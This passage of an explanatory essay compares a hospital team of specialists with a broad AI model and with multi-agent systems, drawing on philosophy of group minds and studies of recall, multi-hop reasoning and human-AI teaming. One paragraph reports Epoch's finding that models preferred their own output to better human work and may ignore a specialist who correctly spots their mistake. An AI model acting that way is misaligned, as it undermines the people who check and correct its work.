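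Rupert doubts that such matches go far enough. Thousands of psychology articles document the odd details of human memory, and a team's memory shares few of them. He allows that groups might have a different kind of cognition from ours, but says that defenders of this view would have to show that the two kinds have enough in common to explain similar behaviour. The number of shared details needed depends partly on how broadly we choose to use the word "memory".

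### Members who think differently in company

Wilson's weaker claim, that people can think in some ways only in groups, lies between a purely individual mind and a group mind. For example, the geneticist might remember a patient's bad reaction only when the pharmacologist mentions a particular drug. The geneticist does the remembering, but needs the team to do it. Wilson reads much of Hutchins's account of ship navigation this way, as individual memory that depends on colleagues, log books and spoken bearings. He thinks it is harder to describe national commemorations of wars without saying that a group remembers, and leaves open whether this is possible.

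Wimsatt's tests can't distinguish Wilson's reading from Theiner's, because on both the geneticist would remember less if the hospital broke up the team. The drug that all three doctors would have refused is a harder case for Wilson, because no doctor judges it safe, either in the group or alone. If anyone does, it is the committee. Rupert would say that nobody does, and that the doctors have only agreed to act as if the drug were safe.

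The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa raise a different objection, which they originally aimed at Otto's notebook. They argue that being closely connected to a thinking process doesn't make something part of it. You would soon stop thinking without the oxygen your lungs supply, but breathing isn't a kind of thinking. Adams and Aizawa want defenders of the extended mind to say what makes a process cognitive. If contributing to intelligent behaviour were enough, a lot of ordinary chemistry would count as cognitive.

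Theiner and colleagues say that group cognition escapes this charge. One reason to agree is that the pharmacologist already thinks and is part of the team from the start, rather than being an attachment to one colleague's mind. Adams and Aizawa's demand for a definition is harder to meet. A team might consist entirely of thinkers without itself thinking, just as a choir whose members can all drive isn't itself a driver.

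### What depends on the answer

Defenders of group minds have so far shown that some groups have abilities and even official judgements that don't match those of their members. They haven't shown that we need to add a group's own beliefs to those of its members to explain what the group does. Settling whether a team is a mind wouldn't change how capable the team is.

Whether a team counts as a mind could change whom we blame. Suppose the committee approves the drug that each doctor would have refused, and the patient dies. Each doctor gave an honest opinion and followed the rule. List and Pettit think that in some cases the members' blame adds up to less than the act deserves, and that the group itself should bear the rest. If there is no group agent, we have to blame the members more, blame whoever wrote the rule, or accept that some of the blame belongs to nobody. The extended mind raises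 a similar question about harm. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. Taking Otto's notebook would be an example.

Whether a team is conscious is a separate question. Clark and Chalmers argued that beliefs can extend beyond the head, but allowed that experiences may not. Theiner and colleagues think consciousness clearly doesn't carry over to groups, and List also separates a group's beliefs from any feelings it might have. A few philosophers think groups might be conscious, including Eric Schwitzgebel, who published *If materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious* in 2015. Even without any experience, a group could store and use information, as most people assume a computer does.

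### What "integrated" means

People on both sides often say that a real mind is integrated in a way that a team is not, but "integrated" can mean several things. Rupert offers one of the more exact definitions. On his account, the parts of a cognitive system work together in changing combinations to produce many kinds of intelligent behaviour. To identify the system, we would ask how likely each part is to contribute to a given kind of behaviour when certain other parts are contributing. The system consists of the parts that recur in the likely combinations across many kinds of behaviour.

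For example, your brain's ways of detecting edges and judging distance both help you avoid furniture, catch a ball and pour tea. The geneticist and the pharmacologist may work together just as reliably on difficult cases, but neither helps the other cook dinner or tell a joke. By this measure, the team is integrated for one purpose and hardly at all for others. *Group cognition*, a chapter in a Routledge companion to philosophy, describes the related objection that group cognition is often intermittent and short-lived.

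Rupert also notices that a person can do far more kinds of things than any single part of their brain, while a court or a navigation team can do far fewer kinds of things than any of its members. He admits that some systems that have nothing to do with thinking would also meet his measure, so he treats it as a requirement for cognition, not a complete definition.

Following a single piece of information is a more useful way to compare what systems can do. We can ask how fast information in one part affects the others, how completely it reaches them, and whether this happens automatically or only if someone decides to ask or tell.

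| Where the information is | How fast | How fully | How automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inga's memory | Usually about a second | With much of what she associates with it | Often comes to mind without effort |
| Otto's notebook | Several seconds | Only what he wrote | He has to look, but always does |
| A speed marker in a cockpit | A glance | One number | The pilot sees it on checking the speed |
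| A colleague in another department | Minutes to days | What fits into a conversation or message | Someone has to think of asking or telling |

These are rough estimates, but they show that integration doesn't depend simply on whether information is inside a head. A pilot can read the marker faster than most people could recall a number they memorised half an hour earlier, and Tetris players rotate shapes faster on the screen than in their minds. The marker is limited in another way, because it shows only a speed.

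Clark and Chalmers argue that information can count as a belief even if the connection to it is slow or narrow, provided the information is easy enough to get. They imagine Lucy, whose memory is only weakly connected to the rest of her brain, and say she still believes the museum is on 53rd Street. That may be right about belief, but the weak connection would matter a great deal if Lucy had to compare twenty facts before a meeting ended. So two systems could equally count as minds and still differ greatly in what they can do.

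Losses at each step also compound. Suppose the geneticist thinks to ask the pharmacologist 80% of the time it would help, the pharmacologist's answer includes the important fact 80% of the time, and the geneticist takes it seriously 80% of the time. The fact affects the geneticist's decision in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of those cases. If the decision depends on two such facts, each obtained independently, both affect it only 26% of the time. A good directory improves the first step, practice at explaining improves the second, and trust improves the third. A team that improved only one step, from 80% to 100%, would still lose more than a third of the facts.

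More integration isn't always better, though. Theiner and colleagues describe a puzzle in which each person in a network has to choose a different colour from their neighbours. Groups solved it faster when people could see only their immediate neighbours than when they could see more of the network. Theiner and Sutton (2014) argue that groups benefit only from certain kinds of dependence among their members, and only in surprisingly fragile conditions. If the pharmacologist is wrong about a drug, and the team instantly shares and completely trusts every opinion, three people will make the same mistake.

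## One broad model compared with a team, mechanism by mechanism

When the geneticist needs a fact from the pharmacologist, the team can lose it because nobody asks, because the answer leaves out the important part, or because nobody takes it seriously. A broad model's knowledge sits in one network, but that doesn't prevent all of these losses. The model still has to find the right fact among everything it learned, connect it to the case and catch its own mistakes.

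| Step | Three specialists | One broad model |
|---|---|---|
| Find the knowledge | Think of asking, and know whom to ask | Recall a fact from a question that may look nothing like the text it learned from |
| Put it into words | Explain it to someone from another field | Write out intermediate steps if the problem needs them |
| Combine it | Someone has to hear both facts and see the link | The model has to recall both facts and see the link |
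| Check it | Colleagues with different training can object | The model rereads its work, or another copy does |
| Act | Examine the patient and operate equipment | Use software, or ask people to act |
| Survive replacement | Train the newcomer and update everyone's directories | Start another copy, or move to a new version |

### Facts that a model has but can't find

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word in large amounts of text. In 2024 Lukas Berglund and colleagues described a weakness of such models called the reversal curse. A model trained on "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" could answer a question about what Barrington had directed, but often couldn't answer one about who had directed the film. A weakness like this could matter in medicine, because textbooks usually go from a disease to its symptoms, and a doctor making a diagnosis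 has to work from symptoms to disease.

The problem is clearest in small models. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) almost never answered reversed questions correctly after learning facts in one direction. Changing the mix of training examples raised its success rate to 50%. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that the failures largely disappear when models see facts in both orders during training.

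Even a model that can recall a fact both forwards and backwards may not have stored it as a single fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared models' internal activity when they recalled a fact in each direction. The two patterns had no more in common than the patterns for two different facts, which suggests that the models had stored each direction separately. The models were small, and the tests could have missed a complicated link between the two patterns. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that knowledge is integrated just because it is all in one network.

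Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues at Google also tested much larger models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), they asked 13 models about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the passage leading up to the fact and checked whether it could supply the rest. They then asked about the fact without the passage, in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both released in 2025, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but when they had to answer immediately, they couldn't reliably recall a quarter to a third of them.

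These models can also "think" by writing out intermediate text before they answer. Thinking reduced the share of facts they failed to recall to 11% or 12%. It also nearly removed the reversal curse. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. With thinking, the figures were about 95% and 93%.

Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly as many facts from little-read Wikipedia pages as from popular ones, but it had more trouble recalling the obscure ones. Without thinking, it recalled 63% of the obscure facts it had stored and 85% of the popular ones. Thinking helped more with the obscure facts, but it only narrowed the gap from 21 percentage points to 12.5. Wikipedia readership is only a rough guide to how obscure a medical fact is, but a model might fail to recall something it has learned about a subject like a rare genetic disorder.

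Calderon and colleagues also found that reversed questions were no harder than direct ones when the models could choose from a list of answers. The models could recognise answers they couldn't produce. Doctors may therefore get more from a model by asking it to consider each of ten possible diagnoses than by asking an open question, much as a coordinator can help a team by going through its specialties in turn.

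*Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that writing down related facts while thinking helps a model recall the right one, but that if the model invents one of those facts, its final answer is more likely to be wrong. A colleague's mistaken remark can mislead a discussion in the same way.

### Joining two facts

The hospital patient's diagnosis depends on connecting two facts as well as recalling them. Researchers study such connections with two-hop questions, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" A model has to recall that Nikola Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. If it has to answer immediately, it can't write down "86" first, so it must make the connection inside the network.

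Early results were poor. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models including GPT-4o, after being taught invented facts, couldn't join two of them without written steps, though they could sometimes join a new fact to a familiar one. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues left out questions that a model might answer because it had seen the first and last items together in its training text. The best models joined the facts about 80% of the time when the link between them was a country, but only 5% when it was a year.

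Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, looked for the cause in a small network they had trained. Each layer of such a network works on the output of the one before. On a two-hop question, the lower layers correctly found the middle item, such as Tesla's age. The upper layers then had to look up the second fact, but often they had never learned to, because when the model learned single facts, the lower layers had already found the answer and the upper layers only had to pass it on. The model did much better when the researchers redesigned it so that information went through the same layers twice.

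More training also helps, but slowly. Yao, Du and colleagues found in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* that the training data a small model needs grows exponentially with the number of hops. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with eight billion parameters struggled even when the prompt contained every fact they needed. They were told three people's birth years and which other people were born in the same years, then asked when one of those others was born. The best models were right about half the time, compared with a third for guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers added some background text.

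The largest models have improved a great deal. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested several generations of models on questions like the one about Tesla, without letting them write out any reasoning.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

None of the models did much better than chance on four hops. Opus 4 and Gemini got their scores with the numbers from 1 to 300 added after the question. The numbers contain no useful information, but they give the network more room to compute before it answers, and adding them raised Gemini's two-hop score from 46% to 60%. In informal tests later in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered some questions with four or five hops at once, but often failed on others.

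In a hospital, the model would be free to write out its reasoning. It could write that the patient has a certain gene variant, that the variant slows the breakdown of a certain drug, and that the patient takes that drug. Each step then requires only one hop. So a broad model often combines facts much as a team does, by putting one into words and then using those words to find the next. Its advantage is that the same network writes and reads the words, so it never has to explain a drug to someone from another field.

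Writing out its steps can't help a model use a fact it never recalls. Suppose the file includes the slightly odd salt reading that the kidney specialist dismissed. The model has both the reading and the genetic knowledge that would explain it, which already puts it ahead of the team. But it still has to connect them without anyone asking whether the salt level might have a genetic cause. The two-hop tests provide little evidence about whether it can, because every question indicates which facts are needed.

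Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, and OpenAI's results from October span most of mathematics. These results don't settle whether models can join distant fields, because a model can solve problems in many fields by using each field's own methods. To show that it had joined two fields, an expert would have to trace where the ideas in a particular solution came from.

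### Remembering earlier cases

A specialist who sees an unusual case on Monday will probably remember it on Friday. A model's network normally stays the same after training, so a new session starts without anything the model worked out in the last one, unless a person or program has saved notes. Coda-Forno and colleagues point out that models tend to use information in a prompt more flexibly than information they learned in training. Notes about Monday's case might therefore be more useful than retraining the model on it, if they include the right details and reach the model when it needs them.

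How well models improve with experience is less clear. Blockworks' *Friday Charts* quotes a comparison by the research group Epoch AI, which had people and models play *Earthborne Rangers*, a long and complex board game. People started with low scores, but the best players had mastered the game after five attempts. No model Epoch tested reached that level, though GPT-6 Astra had apparently not yet been tested. The comparison covers only one game and measures models against the best human players, but it suggests that newer models have made less progress in learning from experience than in joining facts.

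Long projects cause a related problem, because the information a model needs may be scattered across many files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test in which models had to complete projects that would last several weeks, using thousands of emails, chat threads and meeting transcripts. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. The newer Fable 5.2 scored 66.1% on a later version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, but that score includes credit for partly finished work, so it doesn't show how many projects the model completed.

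### The Procter & Gamble experiment

These tests don't measure how much a model's help is worth compared with a colleague's. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) reports a field experiment that measured this at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble.

Between May and July 2024, 791 employees in research and development or commercial roles took part in one-day online workshops. Each worked on a real problem from their own part of the business, for example by proposing a new product or packaging. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, and with or without an AI tool based on GPT-4. Every pair had one technical and one commercial member, and everyone with AI received an hour's training.

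Each individual or pair came up with five ideas, chose one and developed it into a proposal. Experts rated the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them or whether AI had helped. The table gives score differences in units of standard deviation, a measure of how much scores typically vary.

| | Proposals | Quality compared with individuals without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals without AI | 154 | (baseline) |
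| Pairs without AI | 115 | +0.24 |
| Individuals with AI | 155 | +0.37 |
| Pairs with AI | 126 | +0.39 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a pair without AI would beat an individual without AI about 57% of the time, and an individual with AI would do so about 60% of the time. So on average, AI helped a professional at least as much as a colleague from the other side of the business did. Giving AI to pairs raised their scores by only 0.15, which was not statistically significant. But pairs with AI were the most likely to write a proposal that ranked in the top tenth. About 15% of their proposals did, compared with about 8% for individuals with AI and 6% for individuals without it.

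AI also helped some people for whom a human partner made little difference. Among employees who rarely developed new products, pairs without AI did hardly any better than individuals without AI (+0.02), probably because neither member had much experience to offer, but individuals with AI gained 0.32. Where the individual or at least one member of the pair regularly developed new products, pairs without AI gained 0.31 and individuals with AI gained 0.43.

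The experiment also tested whether AI could bring technical and commercial expertise together. Among people working alone without AI, technical staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones. With AI, this difference disappeared. Someone from marketing could apparently get some of what an engineer would have contributed from the model.

There is only thin evidence that AI helped pairs blend their technical and commercial expertise. Proposals from pairs without AI tended to be either technical or commercial, perhaps because one member had dominated, while pairs with AI produced more proposals in between. But pairs without AI scored 0.564 on the statistic the researchers used, only slightly above the roughly 0.556 that a perfectly even spread of proposals would score. A proposal in the middle of the scale may also contain little of either kind of knowledge.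 And more balanced proposals didn't receive significantly higher ratings, so balance probably doesn't explain why AI improved quality.

People who worked without AI were better at choosing among their ideas. Pairs without AI picked the best of their five ideas about half the time, compared with about 37% for people who used AI and 20% for a random choice. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that AI may have encouraged people to like their first ideas, whereas a colleague is more likely to object. AI improved the ideas enough to outweigh the worse choices.

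The experiment can't show how a practised team compares with a broad model. The partners were mostly strangers with one day to work together, so they had little chance to learn who knew what or to develop routines. No proposal came from AI alone, so the results measure how much AI adds to a professional's work. The ratings covered early proposals, not finished products. Four of the researchers worked for Procter & Gamble, and the company had given money to a Harvard institute where several others worked. These ties could not easily have influenced the ratings, because the experts who gave them didn't know which proposals involved AI.

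Three specialists who had worked together for ten years might do better than these pairs, but current models are also far better than GPT-4. We can't tell from this experiment which gain would be larger.

### What single models can do now

The Remote Labor Index is a better guide to current ability. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often human judges rate the result at least as good as a paid professional's (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). The 240 projects are worth $144,000 in total (The Decoder, *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*). The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of them in October 2025 and 16.1% by July 2026. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

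The projects include architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Few freelancers could do more than a small part of that list, so matching the model's range would take a sizeable team. But a single professional could usually complete any one project, so the index doesn't test whether the model can combine several kinds of expertise on one difficult problem.

Models did less well on work that depends on knowing an organisation. Epoch AI tested them on its own employees' work, including graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that such tasks require models to gather context and use tools as employees do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

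On average, Fable 5.2 earned 82% of the available marks and GPT-6.2 Astra earned 65%. But a report can meet most of the requirements and still be unusable if it misses the main finding. Hong found that on research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key results. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A model with that preference is a poor judge of its own mistakes and may ignore a specialist who has correctly spotted one.

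### Copying a model and forming a team

If the hospital's three specialists turn out to be excellent together and another hospital wants a team like theirs, it has to find three more specialists, who then need months or years to learn to work together. If a broad model does well, its owner can start a second copy with the same trained network and the same notes. The number of copies depends mainly on computing power, and Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that planned data centres could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

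But each copy has the same faults as the original. If the model consistently misjudges one drug, the error will affect every hospital that uses the model, while a pharmacologist's mistaken belief usually affects one hospital.

When the model's owner replaces it with a newer version, a hospital's doctors may also have to relearn when to trust it, as they would if a colleague were replaced. Greenblatt found, for example, that Claude Opus 4 did better on the two-hop questions than its successor, Opus 4.5. A copy sent to another hospital arrives without the doctors who know how to work with it.

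### Where a team still has an advantage

People from different fields tend to make different mistakes, which makes it easier for them to catch each other's. Suppose three doctors each have an 80% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, a majority of them will be right 89.6% of the time. If three copies of a model are also right 80% of the time but always make the same mistakes, consulting all three is no better than consulting one.

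Real cases fall somewhere in between. Copies of a model don't always give the same answer, and doctors who trained together may share a false belief. But AI may still offer less variety, since Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that proposals written with AI were more similar in meaning than those written without it. If so, a team's differences may be most useful when the model is confidently wrong, provided someone on the team is willing to disagree with it.

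A team can also act on the world directly, though models are catching up where the work is on a screen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on a test of using ordinary computer programs, at about 40 minutes per task. The model's predecessor scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. A model with the right access could order a blood test or update a prescription. It can't press on a patient's abdomen to find where it hurts, so it has to ask someone else to do that and depends on how well they describe the result.

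The team's last advantage is knowledge that nobody writes down. A nurse may know that the ward's scales read two kilograms too high, or that a particular patient always says "fine" when in pain. Either fact could affect the dose of a drug, and a broad model could use it immediately if someone typed it in, but the nurse may not realise that it matters. The model could ask whether the staff have noticed anything that isn't in the file, but it would probably learn more by asking how they weighed the patient.

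## Teams that include AI, and teams made of AI agents

A hospital with three specialists and a broad AI model can have the specialists consult the model in their meeting, or it can run several copies of the model and have them divide the case among themselves. Both arrangements are teams, so they can gain from dividing the work but can also lose facts that no member mentions.

### A colleague who knows something about everything

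A geneticist takes drug questions to the team's pharmacologist because nobody else on the team can answer them. A broad model changes this because it can offer an answer on every topic. In the team's shared directory of who knows what, the model could plausibly be listed under almost every topic, so the listing would do little to help members judge when to trust its answers.

The specialists therefore have to learn where the model is reliable. They can learn a lot about a person from a few observations, since a pharmacologist who answers a hard question about doses correctly will almost certainly answer the easy ones correctly too. That inference is less safe for a model, which may explain a rare disorder correctly and then overlook a line in the patient's file. The specialists also lose the cues that helped Hollingshead's couples, who could tell from a partner's voice or face which of them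 was right. A model can state how confident it is, but in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found that the stated confidence of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was a poor guide to which of its answers were wrong.

Adding a model may also change what people learn. If it reads every drug safety notice, the pharmacologist can stop reading them, which saves time. But people become experts partly because colleagues keep sending them questions, and a pharmacologist who gets fewer questions has less reason to keep up. After a few years, the team might have nobody who could tell when the model was wrong about a drug. Transactive memory theory predicts this, but there is little direct evidence yet. In a one-day workshop at Procter & Gamble, AI removed the difference between technical and commercial employees' proposals, but one day is too short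 to show whether people stop learning their own specialty.

A model could also keep the team's directory. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* suggests that AI could track expertise and tell collaborators who knows what. Unlike a human coordinator, it would rarely be too busy to answer. *Hivemind* (2026) goes further, proposing that each employee's AI assistant keep traces of that person's work and query the other assistants on that person's behalf. The geneticist's assistant might then find the odd salt reading that the kidney specialist dismissed, even though neither doctor thought to ask about it. The assistants could find only what had been recorded, so they would miss a nurse's unspoken knowledge that the ward's scales read too high.

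### Intensive-care teams with an adaptive ventilator

*Human-AI teaming* (Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues, 2023) is one of the few studies of transactive memory in medical teams with AI. It observed 45 teams of four intensive-care doctors and nurses as they treated a simulated patient in a life-threatening condition. The AI was a ventilator that adjusts itself to the patient's breathing, not a language model.

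The researchers coded 9,850 events from video, such as consulting the ventilator, asking a colleague, suggesting a diagnosis or voicing a doubt. They calculated which events followed each other more often than chance. In the better-performing half of the teams, people who had just consulted the ventilator were more likely than chance to suggest a new explanation or voice a doubt. The weaker teams showed no clear link between consulting the ventilator and doing either. In both halves, people who had just asked a colleague were less likely than chance to do either.

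Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to voice a doubt when they can point to a machine's data. That would be valuable in a hospital, where a junior doctor may hesitate to contradict a senior one. But the better teams didn't consult the ventilator more often, and they may just have been better at interpreting its readings. The contrast between consulting the machine and asking a colleague may also arise simply because one question to a colleague often leads to another, while people usually study a screen to form an idea. The study shows how a machine can fit into a team's conversation, but not whether it improves care.

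### Better than people, worse than the better of the two

For a mixed team, the best-member benchmark is the score of the people alone or the AI alone, whichever is higher. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) applied it to 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used older kinds of AI. They repeated the comparison for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which covers 420 papers and uses AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. The table gives the average differences, measured in standard deviations.

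| Human-AI combination compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, the last figure means the combination would beat the better of the two about 40% of the time. That figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. Using the better of the two as the benchmark is also somewhat too strict when people and AI are about equally good, because the better one is chosen after the scores are known.

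The average hides a large difference between cases. In the 2024 analysis, combinations beat both partners by 0.46 when people were better at the task, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two of the three tasks in an experiment that used the same design for all of them:

| Correct answers | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
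| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In nearly all the experiments, a person received the AI's suggestion and then made the final decision. People who are good at a task are probably also good at noticing when the suggestion is wrong, while those who are bad at it will sometimes replace a correct suggestion with their own mistake.

If so, people will add less as models improve. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which doctors scored 74% on diagnostic reasoning without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors' answers reflected little of what the model could contribute.

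Xu and colleagues estimated how much accuracy could improve by combining GPT-5-mini's answers with people's. On a varied set of questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer of people recruited online was right 49.9% of the time. On 8.9% of the questions, the model was wrong and the people were right, so someone who always knew which answer to trust could have reached about 78%. The best method the researchers tried for choosing between the two answers, based on how confident each side was, reached only 69.3%. Showing people the model's two most likely answers helped them mainly when one of those answers was right.

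Specialists might do better than online recruits, and some teams of people and AI do outperform both partners working alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with advice from a language model scored about 10% higher than the better of the two working separately. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, across more than 40,000 diagnoses, groups combining doctors and AI models were more accurate than doctors or models alone, because doctors and models made different mistakes. However, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found no such benefit in forecasting how well new ventures would do. Averaging in the best human expert's forecasts didn't make them more accurate than the best model's alone.

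Success seems to depend on whether the people are reasonably good at the task and wrong about different things. How they share the work may matter too. In the 2026 meta-analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this comes from an exploratory comparison of studies that differ in many other ways. In the hospital, this division would mean that the model searches for drug interactions while the doctors examine the patient, instead of both proposing a diagnosis and the doctors choosing between them.

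### How a team of agents divides its work

Models can also form teams without people. Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system* (2025) describes a research tool in which several agents search at once, for example to find every board member of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500.

A lead agent makes a plan, splits the companies into batches and starts a subagent for each. Each subagent gets its own instructions and an empty context window (the text a model can process at one time). The subagents search the web in parallel. According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a collection of notes on the company's designs, one subagent may work through tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) and send back a summary of only 1,000 to 2,000. The lead agent combines the summaries into an answer.

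The parts of this system correspond roughly to those of a human team:

| | Hospital team | Team of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Directory | Knowing who handles drug questions | The lead agent's record of which subagent has which task |
| Allocation | Forwarding a safety notice to the pharmacologist | Writing instructions for each subagent |
| Retrieval | Asking a colleague | Reading a subagent's summary or searching saved files |
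| Artifacts | The patient's file and dosing tables | Shared task lists, notes and code |

Artifacts are especially important for AI agents because an agent loses whatever is no longer in its context window unless it is saved elsewhere. In *The Code Agent Orchestra*, Osmani describes programming agents that share a task list showing which jobs must wait for others. Like the pilots' speed card, the list stores information so that the agents don't have to remember it. The agents can also message each other directly, and a lock prevents two of them from changing the same file at once.

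Teams of AI agents resemble human teams least in their directories. Three copies of one model have the same training, so labelling one "pharmacologist" doesn't give it knowledge the others lack. The copies differ in what they have read and done since they started. A useful directory for them lists which agent has searched which files, whereas the hospital's directory lists expertise that people developed separately over years.

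Several designs borrow from research on transactive memory. *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (2025) adds a manager that reads the agents' messages after each round and writes a short summary for the next. The summary lists each agent's contributions, what the group has established and what it still disagrees about. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) keeps a profile of each agent's abilities and a record of which combinations of agents have worked well on which tasks, and uses both to assign roles. *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2026) does without a fixed team. Each agent saves records of how it carried out its tasks to a shared store, which any other agent can search before starting a similar task. A new agent would then begin with its predecessors' experience, which a hospital can rarely give a new pharmacologist.

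### Several agents or one, at the same cost

Anthropic's multi-agent system, with Claude Opus 4 leading a group of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents, beat Opus 4 working alone by 90.2% on the company's own research test. Constellation Research reports Anthropic's estimate that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many. Anthropic says multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem, so a fair test would let the single agent use as many.

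Discussion is expensive because every agent has to read what the others wrote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out how many independent answers from a single agent would cost as much as one debate. For K agents and T rounds, the number is

KT + (T − 1) × K(K − 1) × r

where r is the share of one answer's total cost that comes from writing it, as opposed to reading the question. If five agents debate for two rounds and r is one half, the debate costs as much as 10 + 10 = 20 independent answers.

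Taking a vote among agents' independent answers can be more accurate than having the agents debate. In one set of tests that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyses, a model was right 67.0% of the time when it answered once, and five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time. A vote among the five agents' first answers, before any debate, was right 74.7% of the time. Across nine published studies, teams of agents scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than single agents that could answer repeatedly or had a matching budget.

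Debate can make a group of AI agents less accurate because agents also talk each other out of correct answers. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent has a 20% chance of switching to the right answer, and a right agent has a 10% chance of switching to a wrong one. After one round, the share of agents who are right will on average rise to 55% if it started at 50%, but fall to 76% if it started at 80%. The break-even point is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.1), or about 67%, and debate lowers this group's average accuracy when the starting share is higher.

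Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a more general argument. Let C be everything a single agent can read, M the messages that agents write from it, and Y the right answer. If I(Y; C) is the amount of information that C carries about Y, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

because a summary can't contain more about the answer than the text it summarises. An ideal single agent could always write the same summary for itself, and it would still have the original.

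Real models fall short of this ideal when the text is long or full of irrelevant material, and a team that filters the text can then catch up. Tran and Kiela tested the argument on questions that require several facts, using models from three families. They gave a single agent and a team of agents the same number of tokens for thinking. The single agent was the best, or statistically tied with the best, at every token budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning.

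The kind of work matters more than these averages suggest. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure with matched computing budgets. Teams did best on financial analysis that agents could split into separate parts, where a team with a coordinator outperformed a single agent by 80.8%. They did worst on planning in which each step depended on the one before, where agents working separately did 70% worse than a single agent. Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of a task's problems. As models improve, more tasks will pass that point, though people will also give the models harder tasks.

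Teams of agents do especially well when each part of the work can be reliably checked. In *WybeCoder* (2026), agents wrote both computer programs and proofs that the programs were correct, dividing each proof into smaller goals. Giving more computing power to one such team was better than starting a second until the team had made about 1,200 calls to the model. For agents that worked step by step, the limit was about 22 calls. A proof checker immediately shows whether an agent has met its goal, so the others can safely build on its work, whereas the hospital has no such checker for a diagnosis.

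### Facts that agents keep to themselves

Tran and Kiela's inequality assumes that one agent could read everything. When each agent has seen something different, messages between them can add information. Suppose a lamp is on only when an odd number of three switches are up, and each agent can see one switch. Two agents who share what they see still learn nothing about whether the lamp is on, but all three together can work it out.

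Groups of language models are often bad at bringing such facts together. Li and colleagues found this with HiddenBench, their set of hidden-profile tasks. On the three tasks that people also tried, discussion closed only 31% of the gap between partial and full information for GPT-4.1 agents, compared with a little over half for people. The best model in the full test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 67.1% correct after discussion, much better than most. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

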